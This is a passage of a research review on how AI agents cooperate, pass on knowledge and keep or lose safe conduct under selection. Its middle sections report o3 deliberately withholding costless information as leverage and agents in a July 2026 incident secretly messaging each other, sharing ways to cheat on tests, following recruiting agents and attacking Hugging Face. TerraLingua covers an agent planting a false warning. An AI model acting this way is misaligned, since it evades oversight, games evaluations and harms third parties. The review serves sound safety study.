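J_c is the expected collective reward, i and j are the two agents, and π_c is the policy when the collective reward arrives. In the version that worked best, called self-correction, an agent uses its own policy as a stand-in for its partner's, so it needs no access to the partner's network.

When trained for longer (26,000 episodes), even the uncorrected agents reached a fairly high success rate. Agents with self-correction succeeded more consistently than both the uncorrected agents and agents trained with LOLA, an earlier method that uses the partner's policy to anticipate how the partner will learn. The evidence for the correction is mainly experimental. As written, the formula adds a matrix of second derivatives to a vector, which is undefined, and the derivation assumes that the reward can be separated into individual and collective parts.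 The experiments covered only two agents in a very simple world.

Notes and shared files can be hidden gifts too, because an agent that uses a note may not know who wrote it, and the writer may never find out whether anyone read it. The writer shares in a group reward, but training still has to connect that reward to the note.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Language models can understand a request to cooperate without first learning by trial and error that helping works. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether eight models from 2025 would help when they lost nothing by it. In each run, ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had each piece. Agents could request and send pieces without limit,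 and senders kept their own copies.

In the game, an agent earned $10,000 for completing a task and nothing for supplying information to others. The instructions told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total, but that total didn't affect what each agent was paid. Since sending information cost nothing, a mixed reward with any positive value of t would have favoured sending it.

A simple program completed 204 tasks per run by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. General ability was not clearly related to results across the eight models tested, though eight is too few to rule out a relationship.

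Yadav and colleagues then tested whether models that failed to cooperate were unwilling or unable to do so. In one test, the program sent all the requests, and the models only had to answer them. In another, the program answered all requests, and the models had to ask for what they needed and submit their tasks. The researchers also tried three remedies in the original game. The first was an explicit protocol for agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks as soon as possible. The second was a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information shared. The third was to hide other agents' earnings, public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier reasoning, in case comparison with others made the agents competitive. Hiding this information raised o3's output by 22% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

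The table gives results for six of the models as a percentage of the simple program's 204 tasks.

| Model | Original game | Program sends requests | Program answers requests | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
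| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

There is strong evidence that o3 deliberately withheld information. It did very well when the program answered its requests, so it understood the game. In 39% of the private reasoning the researchers examined, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned this way.

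The evidence about o3-mini is weaker. The model answered about 95% of requests in the original game, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests instead. Unwillingness alone doesn't explain that drop, so the automated requests may have disrupted its play in some other way.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that play incompetently and that bonuses help models that don't cooperate. Only o3 fits the claim about bonuses well. It nearly tripled its output with the bonus, whereas GPT-5-mini, which they also classify as uncooperative, gained more from the protocol. Some models may have been willing to help but unsure what the general instruction required.

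Rewarding agents for each piece of information they share also differs from a group reward, because the sender gets the bonus even if nobody uses the information. The program cancelled duplicates, so agents could not collect more bonuses by sending the same piece repeatedly. A bonus for teaching would need a similar safeguard against useless lessons.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests found a way to exchange messages. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research investigated what they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Questions and requests were common on the first evening, but messages sharing information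 and ideas soon outnumbered them, by about 37,000 to 19,000 over the whole period studied. Most of the sharing was about ways to cheat on the tests, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Some agents risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the others. Agents acting as recruiters pressured some of them, particularly those with little working time left, while others volunteered. One volunteer wrote that it would never see the information its experiment produced but that providing it "would be altruistic". Another agent proposed such an experiment but later abandoned its own because it judged the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its task.

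### Why the agents helped one another

OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes the communication to training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through a collaboration tool, and it later found rare cases in training where agents without the tool had improvised their own ways to collaborate. The company believes that these agents first generalised from training with the tool, where working together is beneficial, and that further training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the same explanation.

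In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This supports the claim that training strengthened the behaviour. It is unclear what kind of reward was responsible, because "multi-agent training" covers several schemes, such as rewarding every agent for the group's result or rewarding helpers according to how well the agent in charge does. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

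Group reward could explain the sacrifices most directly. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their task, and one of them can give up its own chance to raise the others' to 30%. The expected number of solved tasks rises from 1 to 1.2. In the mixed reward, training would reinforce this sacrifice if t were above 0.83. An agent trained this way might keep helping in a test that scores only that agent. Its willingness to take a risk should then depend on how much the others stand to gain, as seems to have been the case for the agent that abandoned its experiment. However, this explanation requires that agents had their own scores to give up during training, so it wouldn't apply to a helper that never submits an answer.

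Agents might instead have learned to do what other agents tell them. In a system where one agent divides up the work, a helper can earn its reward by carrying out its assignments without considering the group's interests. This explanation fits the recruiters' success and OpenAI's observation that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. It fits the volunteers less well, although they may have treated another agent's proposal much like an instruction.

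Individual advantage probably explains much of the ordinary sharing. An agent that answers questions may get answers in return, and Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades. Some of the agents that took risks also believed their own score was already lost, so they had little to lose by helping. But an agent whose run is about to end can't benefit from information that arrives afterwards.

Self-interested agents might still agree in advance to draw lots to decide who makes the sacrifice. With five agents and the figures above, each would have a 24% chance of success before the draw, compared with 20% if there were no draw. But training each agent only on its own score would not teach the loser to keep its promise, because a loser that kept it would score nothing in that run.

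The agents may also have been imitating people. Language models learn from much human writing about teamwork and sacrifice, and a board full of requests for help resembles many online forums. Human writing alone can't explain their behaviour, though, because o3 also learned from it and treated free information as something to bargain with. People write about bargaining too, so later training or the situation must influence which behaviour a model adopts.

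Several of these explanations may be partly right. The most informative experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks under different reward rules. Researchers would reward each copy in one set for its own score, those in a second set for their group's score, and those in a third for carrying out a lead agent's assignments. They would then give each agent a separate task and a chance to help others when doing so would leave it worse off.

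Four changes to that test would help to separate the explanations:

- Varying the benefit to the other agents. Agents shaped by group reward should help more when the benefit is larger, even if nobody asks.
- Having another agent order a sacrifice that plainly helps nobody. Agents that have learned to follow instructions should tend to obey, while agents weighing the group's benefit should refuse.
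- Removing any chance of a return, for example by ending the helper's run immediately afterwards. Help based on individual advantage should mostly disappear.
- Running the same test on the model before any reinforcement learning. If it already helps about as much, human text is the likelier source.

OpenAI could also check its existing training records. If improvised collaboration first became common on tasks with a joint reward, then spread to tasks that scored each agent separately, group reward would become the most likely explanation. If it grew just as quickly in models that had only ever been scored individually, OpenAI's explanation would be doubtful.

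## Choosing agents by what their successors achieve

A group reward credits an agent for what others achieve alongside it. A developer can also wait to see how well an agent's successors do before deciding whether to keep the agent or make more copies of it. Anything useful the agent hands on then counts in its favour, even if handing it on lowered its own score.

Suppose agent A scores 50 and its successors average 52, while agent B scores 45 and its successors average 60. A developer who selects agents by their own scores keeps A, while one who selects them by their successors' scores keeps B. B may have scored 5 points lower because it spent time on notes or tools that only its successors use. But its successors may have been lucky, or B's design may have left more room for improvement.

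When A and B are new, they have no successors, so the developer must first choose between them by their own scores. If the developer pools all the results in a lineage, those scores can outweigh the successors' results for some time. Suppose A and B have each taken 100 tests, and the successors of each have taken 25 in total. A's lineage has passed 63 of 125 tests and B's has passed 60, so A is still ahead. B's lineage overtakes A's only when the successors on each side have taken more than about 62 tests.

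The scheme also credits an agent only for its own descendants. If B taught an unrelated agent, the improvement would count towards that agent's lineage.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents that rewrite their own code. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

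Each agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and the code that lets it edit files, run commands and organise its work. A child inherits all of its parent's code, plus one change that the parent makes. A round on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
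3. The resulting child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the program discards it.
4. Otherwise the child attempts another 50 tasks. If it solves more than 40% and ranks among the top two agents, it attempts 140 more.
5. The child joins the archive and can become a parent itself.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its own score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it doesn't depend on how well those children do. If A and B had the same number of children, A would be more likely to become a parent.

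Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

Two agents in the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which always used the latest working agent as the parent, and it did worse.

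They assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, because rewriting its own code is a coding task.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

That assumption is what Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, set out to test. Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors. They call a lineage a "clade", a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. They define an agent's worth as the expected score of the best agent that its lineage will contain when the run ends:

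CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every agent a′ in the lineage of a

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, and U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. Nobody knows this value during the run, so the program estimates it from the tests so far:

estimate(a) = S / (S + F)

Here S and F are the passes and failures of the whole lineage, including agent a.

Pooling test results helps because each agent takes few tests. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the program has created about 55 agents by its 800th test, so each has taken about 15 tests on average. For an agent that solves half its tasks, 15 tests give a standard error of 13 percentage points. Pooling the results of ten similar agents reduces the standard error to 4 points.

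To choose a parent, the program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its lineage's pass rate, and picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when the lineage has taken few tests, so its agents still have a chance of being picked. As the budget runs down, the program narrows the distributions, which favours the leading agents more. It chooses which agent to test next in the same way, but uses each agent's own results instead of its lineage's. It tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a weak new agent early.

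CMP is defined by the best agent in a lineage, but the estimate is an average over the lineage. A lineage with scores of 30, 30 and 75 contains a better agent than one with scores of 50, 50 and 50, but its average is only 45. Testing high scorers more often reduces this problem by giving them more weight. Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a program with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, but the proof doesn't cover the estimate.

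After the runs, the researchers checked how well different measures predicted the pass rate of an agent's best descendant. The correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. SICA, in the table, is another self-modifying coding agent that selects agents by their own scores.

| Measure | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.28 | 0.38 |
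| Own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Lineage estimate, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from the lineage estimate. The estimate therefore had to predict the best branch from the others.

This is reasonable evidence that an agent's own score is a weak guide to what its descendants will achieve. Some of the weakness is noise from short tests, though, and need not mean that good coders are poor at improving themselves. The advantage of the lineage estimate is less certain. Without the weighting, its correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for own score. Each measure was also tested on agents from its own program's run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more children to lineages with high estimates, so those lineages have more chances to contain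 a high score.

The performance gains were modest. After 800 tests, the best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot the figures were 30.5% and 27.1%. The new program used less than half as much processor time on SWE-bench, but it also ran many tests and modifications in parallel, which would save time under any selection rule.

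A longer run of 8,000 tests raised the agent's pass rate on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the program had never used, the rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so the agent had not merely adapted to its tests.

When the run ends, the program chooses which agent to return based on each agent's own results. The lineage affects which agents have children, but not which one the developer uses.

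### Sharing between lineages

Both machines keep the branches of the family tree apart, so a tool invented in one branch can't reach another. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let agents learn from each other's records. In each round, the program picks the two agents with the highest values of

score = α · √nov

where α is the agent's pass rate and nov is its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of the four most similar agents. If A has a pass rate of 50 and a novelty of 0.16, its score is 20. If B has a pass rate of 45 and a novelty of 0.25, its score is 22.5. B ranks higher because it solves unusual tasks, and its successors' results play no part.

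Each of the two parents contributes the changes made to its code, its attempt at a randomly chosen task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. Both parents receive all of this material. A language model turns it into suggestions for each parent, and each parent then produces one child.

Weng and colleagues compared this with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used the same language models and created the same number of agents.

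| | Isolated branches | Shared records |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Best agent, Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Weakest of the top five agents, SWE-bench Verified | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best one | 9 | 17 |
| Important tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Rounds needed to repair a planted bug | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The tools are the clearest evidence of what agents lose in isolation. The best isolated agent lacked four tools, all of which had appeared elsewhere in its family tree but could not reach it. The number of contributors is weaker evidence, because it rises whenever every child draws on two parents' records. The quick repairs are also unsurprising, since the faulty agent could read a working agent's records.

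A single SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 for each method. Ten runs of each would show roughly how much results vary by chance, but would cost about $260,000. There is therefore little independent confirmation. Two other teams have obtained large gains from their own versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but each ran it as a baseline for a rival method. The evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Group-Evolving Agents perform better comes from the teams that built them.

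Sharing in Group-Evolving Agents is automatic, and an agent gains nothing by keeping records that others can use. Doing so may even lower its score. If other agents adopt agent B's tools and start to solve the same unusual tasks, B's novelty might fall from 0.25 to 0.16, which would cut its score from 22.5 to 18. Group-Evolving Agents therefore connects lineages without crediting agents for the help they give. The Huxley-Gödel Machine does credit agents for their descendants, but its lineages stay separate.

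Combining the two would require a way to trace an improvement to the record that led to it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is a step toward this. It compares how different agents attempted the same task to isolate the traits that make a difference when another agent inherits them.

### Whether the agents get better at handing on

An agent can score well because it inherited good code or because its ancestors were good at improving code. Only the second would show skill at passing on knowledge, but a lineage's pass rate reflects both. A cleaner test would give several agents the same code to improve and compare the results.

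In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent wrote every modification. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, whereas they kept rising when the evolved agents modified themselves. The evolved agents had probably become better at writing improvements. Selection on descendants' results can't explain this, because the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't use it.

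Wang and colleagues looked through the code their agents had written. One agent had changed its own procedure to make several modifications per round instead of one, which directly affects how it produces successors. Many agents had also recorded their changes in a file, which their descendants inherited and added to. Wang and colleagues think such a file could encourage far-sighted changes, but they don't report whether any descendant used the records it inherited.

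### Skills and notes for later agents

Other systems keep the agent's code fixed and have the agent write "skills", which are instructions, often with scripts, for use in later tasks. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent consults a library of skills, attempts a task, reflects on the result and revises the library. *SkillForge* (2026) adds selection by giving each skill a fitness value, retiring weak skills and creating variants of others. Both systems keep or discard skills, but neither selects agents for the skills they write.

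Credit for skills is imprecise. By default, *SkillForge* retrieves six skills for a task and gives all six the same reward. This seems to do little harm, since crediting skills individually changed only 21 of 290 decisions about whether to retire a skill, and most of those were close calls on skills that agents seldom used. Chance is a bigger problem. In *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026), the same skill package earned different rewards on repeated trials in 20 of 85 tasks.

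Even imprecise selection may be better than none. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), two language models rewrote skills for 30 rounds without seeing any results. On average, the rewritten skills did 6.0 percentage points worse than the originals, and it didn't matter whether an agent used its own rewrites or the other model's.

Reinforcement learning can reward the writer more directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) trains an agent on sequences of tasks, with a reward designed around its skill library. The agent can then be rewarded for writing a skill that proves useful on a later task. However, the same model writes the skills and later uses them, so the training favours recording useful skills for one's own use.

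Agents can also write notes for a specific successor. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compares ways of handing one coding agent's interrupted task to another. A successor that received only the code had to repeat tests and work out what its predecessor had intended. A successor that received the full record of its predecessor's work started with a long prompt, but it explored less and often used fewer tokens in total. Summaries could also preserve what mattered, but they did harm when they left out crucial evidence or when the successor trusted them too much.

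The loss is worse when a discovery takes several agents to complete. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examines chains of agents that must work out a hidden rule. An early agent sees something important but can't yet tell that it matters, so the agent leaves it out of its note. Later agents then can't combine it with what they see. More elaborate instructions to the writer are a poor remedy. The paper recommends keeping the raw record for whoever writes the next summary, or writing longer summaries where that is impossible.

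Neither of these papers selects writers by how well their successors do. A developer could reward a writer for its successor's gain, as with the tutors described earlier, but would need to know how the successor performs without a note. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* already recommends this baseline for evaluations.

Crediting the writer only for the next agent's gain would not reward it for recording a puzzling fact that becomes useful five agents later. Crediting it for gains along the whole chain would, but the reward would come much later, and the developer would have to separate the writer's contribution from those of all the agents in between.

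### TerraLingua

Agents reproduce without a developer picking the parents in *TerraLingua* (2026), an artificial world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Twenty language-model agents start on a grid where they must find food. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 time steps, and they can spend energy to produce offspring. A child inherits its parent's personality traits, with random changes, but none of its knowledge. However, agents can leave written "artifacts" on the grid, which remain after the writer dies and which newcomers can read and edit.

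The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. The table shows averages for four versions.

| Version | Steps before the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents can write artifacts but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

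Populations that couldn't read artifacts lasted longer on average. The researchers suggest this was because their agents had less to think about. With five runs per version and widely varying results, this is weak evidence that reading did harm, but it doesn't show that written knowledge helped populations survive. Populations whose agents wrote the most died out fastest, and those agents neglected food and reproduction.

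Agents built on earlier artifacts when they could read them. The researchers used other language models to infer which artifacts had influenced each new one, and found the longest chains of influence in the main version. Chains were short when agents couldn't read, which is nearly inevitable. On average, 41% of the agents in an artifact's community read it, compared with 6% of agents outside. Some of this difference follows from how communities were defined, since exchanging artifacts was one of the criteria.

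Selection favors writing artifacts only if they help the writer's own offspring more than they help other agents. The experiments didn't measure whether they do, and any agent that passes by an artifact can read it.

The developer, Cognizant, has also published anecdotes in *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) about agents that left farewell notes or gave away energy shortly before they died. In another, an agent wrote a false warning about food to keep competitors away, so an artifact need not be meant to help its readers.

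Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a version of TerraLingua that the company opened to the public. Staff planted a joke scripture about search rankings. Only eight agents read the original text, but later agents expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. One agent's habit of writing poetry continued through about 28 generations of its descendants, who wrote nearly 6,000 poems.

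These stories show that written ideas and habits can outlast the agents that started them. But Cognizant chose the examples, and people could add material to the world while it ran. There was also no comparison population, so it is unclear whether the poetry helped the lineage grow or the lineage grew for some other reason and passed the habit on.

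## Whether safe conduct survives selection

A habit can become more common because the agents that have it leave more successors, or because agents pick it up along the way. The poetry-writing lineage in TerraLingua left both explanations open. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates them:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is an agent's value for some trait, such as how often it breaks a rule. w is the number of successors the agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is how much an agent's successors differ from it in z, on average.

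The first term, the covariance, is the effect of selection. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term is the effect of imperfect transmission, and it is zero when successors match their predecessors exactly. An agent that stays in the population counts as its own successor, so anything it learns or forgets also belongs in the second term.

Suppose 10% of a population is careless, and careless agents leave an average of 1.2 successors each while careful agents leave 1. Let z be 1 for careless agents and 0 for careful ones. The average number of successors is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, so selection adds 0.018/1.02, or 1.8 percentage points, to the careless share in the first generation. That share reaches about 41% after 10 generations and 81% after 20, even though no individual agent changes its behavior.

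If teaching turns a fifth of careless newcomers careful, selection still adds 1.8 points to the careless share in the first generation, but teaching removes 2.4, so the share falls to 9.4%. It drops below 5% after 13 generations. The share falls whenever teaching converts more than one sixth of careless newcomers, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If teaching converts only a tenth, the share rises and settles at 40%.

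This example assumes a large population, a constant advantage for carelessness, and careful newcomers that never turn careless. Its two most important assumptions are that teaching doesn't reduce the number of successors the teachers have, and that it works equally well however few teachers remain. If careful agents lose 5% of their successors by teaching, they have to convert 21% of careless newcomers instead of 17%. If each careless newcomer meets one random member of the older generation, and a tenth of the meetings with careful agents convert the newcomer, the balance at 40% disappears and the careless agents take over. This happens because newcomers meet fewer teachers as the share of careful agents falls.

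The Price equation holds for any population, but it only describes how a trait's average changes. To predict whether safe conduct will last, a developer needs to know how much carelessness improves an agent's chance of being selected and how conduct changes between generations.

### When every copy faces the same judgment

Carelessness always pays in the example above. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a case where breaking a rule usually pays but is sometimes fatal. Their agent must choose between completing a task and keeping a rule. An assistant might have to decide, for example, whether to share a document. Each generation of a lineage goes through four steps:

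1. All the copies meet the same situation. A share f of them completes the task, and the rest keep the rule.
2. The environment rewards one of the two actions. Its choice, which Brennan and colleagues call the reward state, is the same for every copy.
3. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none.
4. The new copies inherit f.

Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and keeping the rule in the other 20%. An individual copy does best by always completing the task, since this earns a reward 80% of the time. But a lineage whose copies all complete the task dies out the first time the environment rewards keeping the rule, which happens after five generations on average. If 80% of the copies complete the task and 20% keep the rule, a copy picks the rewarded action only 68% of the time on average, but the lineage grows faster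 in the long run than with any other split.

This happens because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. The lineage grows by a factor of m · f when the environment rewards the task and m · (1 − f) when it rewards the rule. If p is how often the environment rewards the task, the average logarithm of growth is

G(f) = log m + p · log f + (1 − p) · log(1 − f)

which is highest when f equals p. Over ten generations, eight of which reward the task, a lineage with f = 0.8 grows by a factor of 0.0067 · m¹⁰. With f = 0.9 the factor is 0.0043 · m¹⁰, and with f = 1 it is zero.

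The growth that a lineage loses by choosing some other f is

D = p · log(p/f) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For p = 0.8 and f = 0.9, it is 0.044 per generation. At that rate, after 100 generations a lineage with f = 0.9 is about 1% as large as one with f = 0.8.

If people never reward the task in some situation, p is 0 and the fastest-growing lineage never breaks the rule there, so selection can preserve strict obedience. But selection preserves whatever the environment rewards. Where people reward rule-breaking 80% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage breaks the rule 80% of the time.

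The result also depends on the copies being judged together. If a separate customer judged each copy, good and bad judgments would average out, and the lineage would grow fastest by always completing the task. If all copies share one judgment in half of the generations, the best f is 0.88, and if they do so in a tenth of generations, it is 0.97. The punishment must also be severe. When rule-breakers leave a tenth as many successors as they otherwise would, the best f is 0.89, and when they leave a fifth as many, it is 1. Brennan and colleagues' assumptions roughly fit a company that withdraws a model from all its customers after one scandal, but not a single dissatisfied customer who switches to another model.

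### Fixed weights and learned conduct

Designers rarely know p in advance. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies for choosing between the task and the rule.

The task-only policy always completes the task. It grows fastest in what Brennan and colleagues call a sandbox, a training environment in which an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is done. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents in this way, by coding score alone. Brennan and colleagues also apply the idea to the OpenAI agents of July 2026, whose tests rewarded only success at the task. For 30% to 40% of the targets, the intended route to success was closed. They acknowledge that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

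The fixed-weight policy weighs the two objectives against each other. Its probability of completing the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(a·T − b·C))

T is how much is at stake in the task, C is how much is at stake in the rule, and a and b are weights the designer sets once. A valuable enough task will always outweigh the rule. Brennan and colleagues simulate an environment of 144 situations in which people never reward the task when C is 2 or more. The best weights for that environment are a = 2.18 and b = 2.98. With these weights and C at 2.5, the agent breaks the rule 0.5% of the time when T is 1, 29% when T is 3 and 97% when T is 5. Setting a to zero would prevent this, but the agent would complete any task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it to.

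The learned policy counts what the environment has rewarded in each situation:

f = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

The agent has encountered the situation n times, and the environment rewarded the task on k of those occasions. The numbers α and β stand for imaginary earlier observations, which give the agent a starting tendency. If both are 1 and the environment rewarded the task in eight of ten encounters, f is 9/12, or 75%. If it never rewarded the task, f is 8% after ten encounters and 1% after 100. The formula doesn't include the stakes, so a task's value can't lead the agent to commit a violation. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards.

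In the simulated environment, the learned policy overtook the best fixed weights after encountering each situation about nine times. After 139 encounters, its growth loss was 0.005 per generation, compared with 0.074 for the fixed weights. The comparison covers only these kinds of policy, and a scoring rule more flexible than fixed weights could do better.

The same average behaviour can arise without any learning. Suppose a population contains many lineages, each with its own fixed value of f. In each generation, the lineages that happened to suit the reward grow. If the starting values follow a Beta distribution, the population's average f follows exactly the counting formula above. An observer who sees only the average therefore can't tell whether agents are learning to behave or selection is removing those that misbehave.

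### What later task-only training undoes

An agent that has learned a rule among people may then train in a sandbox that rewards only the task. Brennan and colleagues work out how long the rule lasts if the people had never rewarded the task. They measure when half the copies start to break the rule, and when an evaluator who checks one copy at each meeting is more likely than not to have found a violation.

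| Memory | Meetings with people before the sandbox | Sandbox meetings until half the copies break the rule | Sandbox meetings until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Gives the latest meeting a weight of 10% | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Gives the latest meeting a weight of 10% | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

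With a hundred times as much experience, a complete reversal takes a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes only about nine times as long. The first violation comes even sooner in a large deployment. With 100 copies, all of them checked, it will probably occur within four sandbox meetings, even after 1,000 meetings with people.

In the last two rows, the agent gradually forgets, and seven sandbox meetings are enough to reverse its socialization, however long that lasted. Forgetting helps the agent adapt when people's judgments change, but its safe conduct then lasts only as long as it keeps returning to an environment that rewards such conduct.

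Brennan and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave like these formulas. The small networks took the two stakes as input and output the probability of completing the task. "State" networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. The others used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an agent's rewarded actions more probable. Some networks trained only on the newest observation, and others replayed their whole history. All trained in the human environment for 20,000 generations and then in a sandbox.

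| Network | Probability of breaking the rule after sandbox training | Probability before the sandbox, at twice the highest task stakes met |
|---|---|---|
| State, full replay | 12% after 21 meetings per situation | 9% |
| State, no replay | Over 97% after 3.5 meetings | 8% |
| REINFORCE, full replay | 0% | 69% |
| REINFORCE, no replay | 100% after 10 meetings | 83% |

Replay made the rule last under both kinds of training. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be to mix earlier examples of safe conduct into all later training. The last column shows that the REINFORCE networks usually broke the rule when the task was worth much more, although they never broke it in situations they had met. Reinforcement learning for language models is closer to REINFORCE than to predicting rewards, so the state network's good results with replay may not carry over to these models.

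Brennan and colleagues don't claim that they do. They propose an experiment that would train an open-weight language model first among people and then in a sandbox, and also in the reverse order. They also list what their own model leaves out. It assumes that the agent recognises each situation and that evaluators always judge correctly, so the agent has no chance to deceive them. The agent also has no third option, such as asking a person what to do. And people may reward conduct that they shouldn't.

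### Hard prohibitions

A designer can make a rule impossible to unlearn by removing the forbidden action. Brennan and colleagues treat such a prohibition as the extreme case of a strong starting assumption. A large β affects the learned policy much as a long record of meetings would if the environment had rewarded following the rule in them.

The table compares several starting assumptions over 139 encounters with one situation. The designer believes that people never reward the task in that situation. This is true in the second and third columns, but in the last column people reward it 5% of the time.

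| Starting assumption | Expected violations by one copy | Chance that none of 100 copies breaks the rule | Chance that a deployment of 100 copies survives the designer's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (β = 1) | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| Moderate (β = 100) | 0.87 | Under 0.01% | 31% |
| Strong (β = 10,000) | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99% sure that people never reward the task | 0.010 | 37% | 4% |
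| Hard prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The third column matters when a single violation ends the whole deployment, for example because a regulator halts it. In that case, only a prohibition is completely safe. But when the designer is wrong, the most protective assumptions are nearly as fatal as a prohibition, because no copy takes the action that people turn out to reward.

The strong assumption and the 99% one look alike in the second column, but the strong one is much harder to reverse in a later sandbox. After 100 meetings with people, reversing it takes about 10,100 sandbox meetings. Reversing the 99% assumption takes 100, the same as the weak one, because the first reward for the task proves the certainty wrong and the agent discards it.

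Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should build in a prohibition when they are sure of the rule and otherwise let the agent learn. If they are unsure and one violation would end the deployment, no policy is certain to survive.

This dilemma is sharp partly because a copy that refuses a rewarded task leaves no successors. In practice, refusing might only lose some business. Suppose copies that refuse a rewarded task keep half their successors, while copies that break the rule when the task is not rewarded keep none. The lineage then grows fastest by always refusing until the environment rewards the task more than half the time. An agent could therefore refuse without exception while its estimate of how often the task is rewarded stays below one half, and still change its mind later. After 100 meetings with people, it would first break the rule only after more than 100 sandbox meetings,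 instead of about 12. Keeping the penalty for refusing mild would therefore do much to protect safe conduct.

### Cooperation among selected language models

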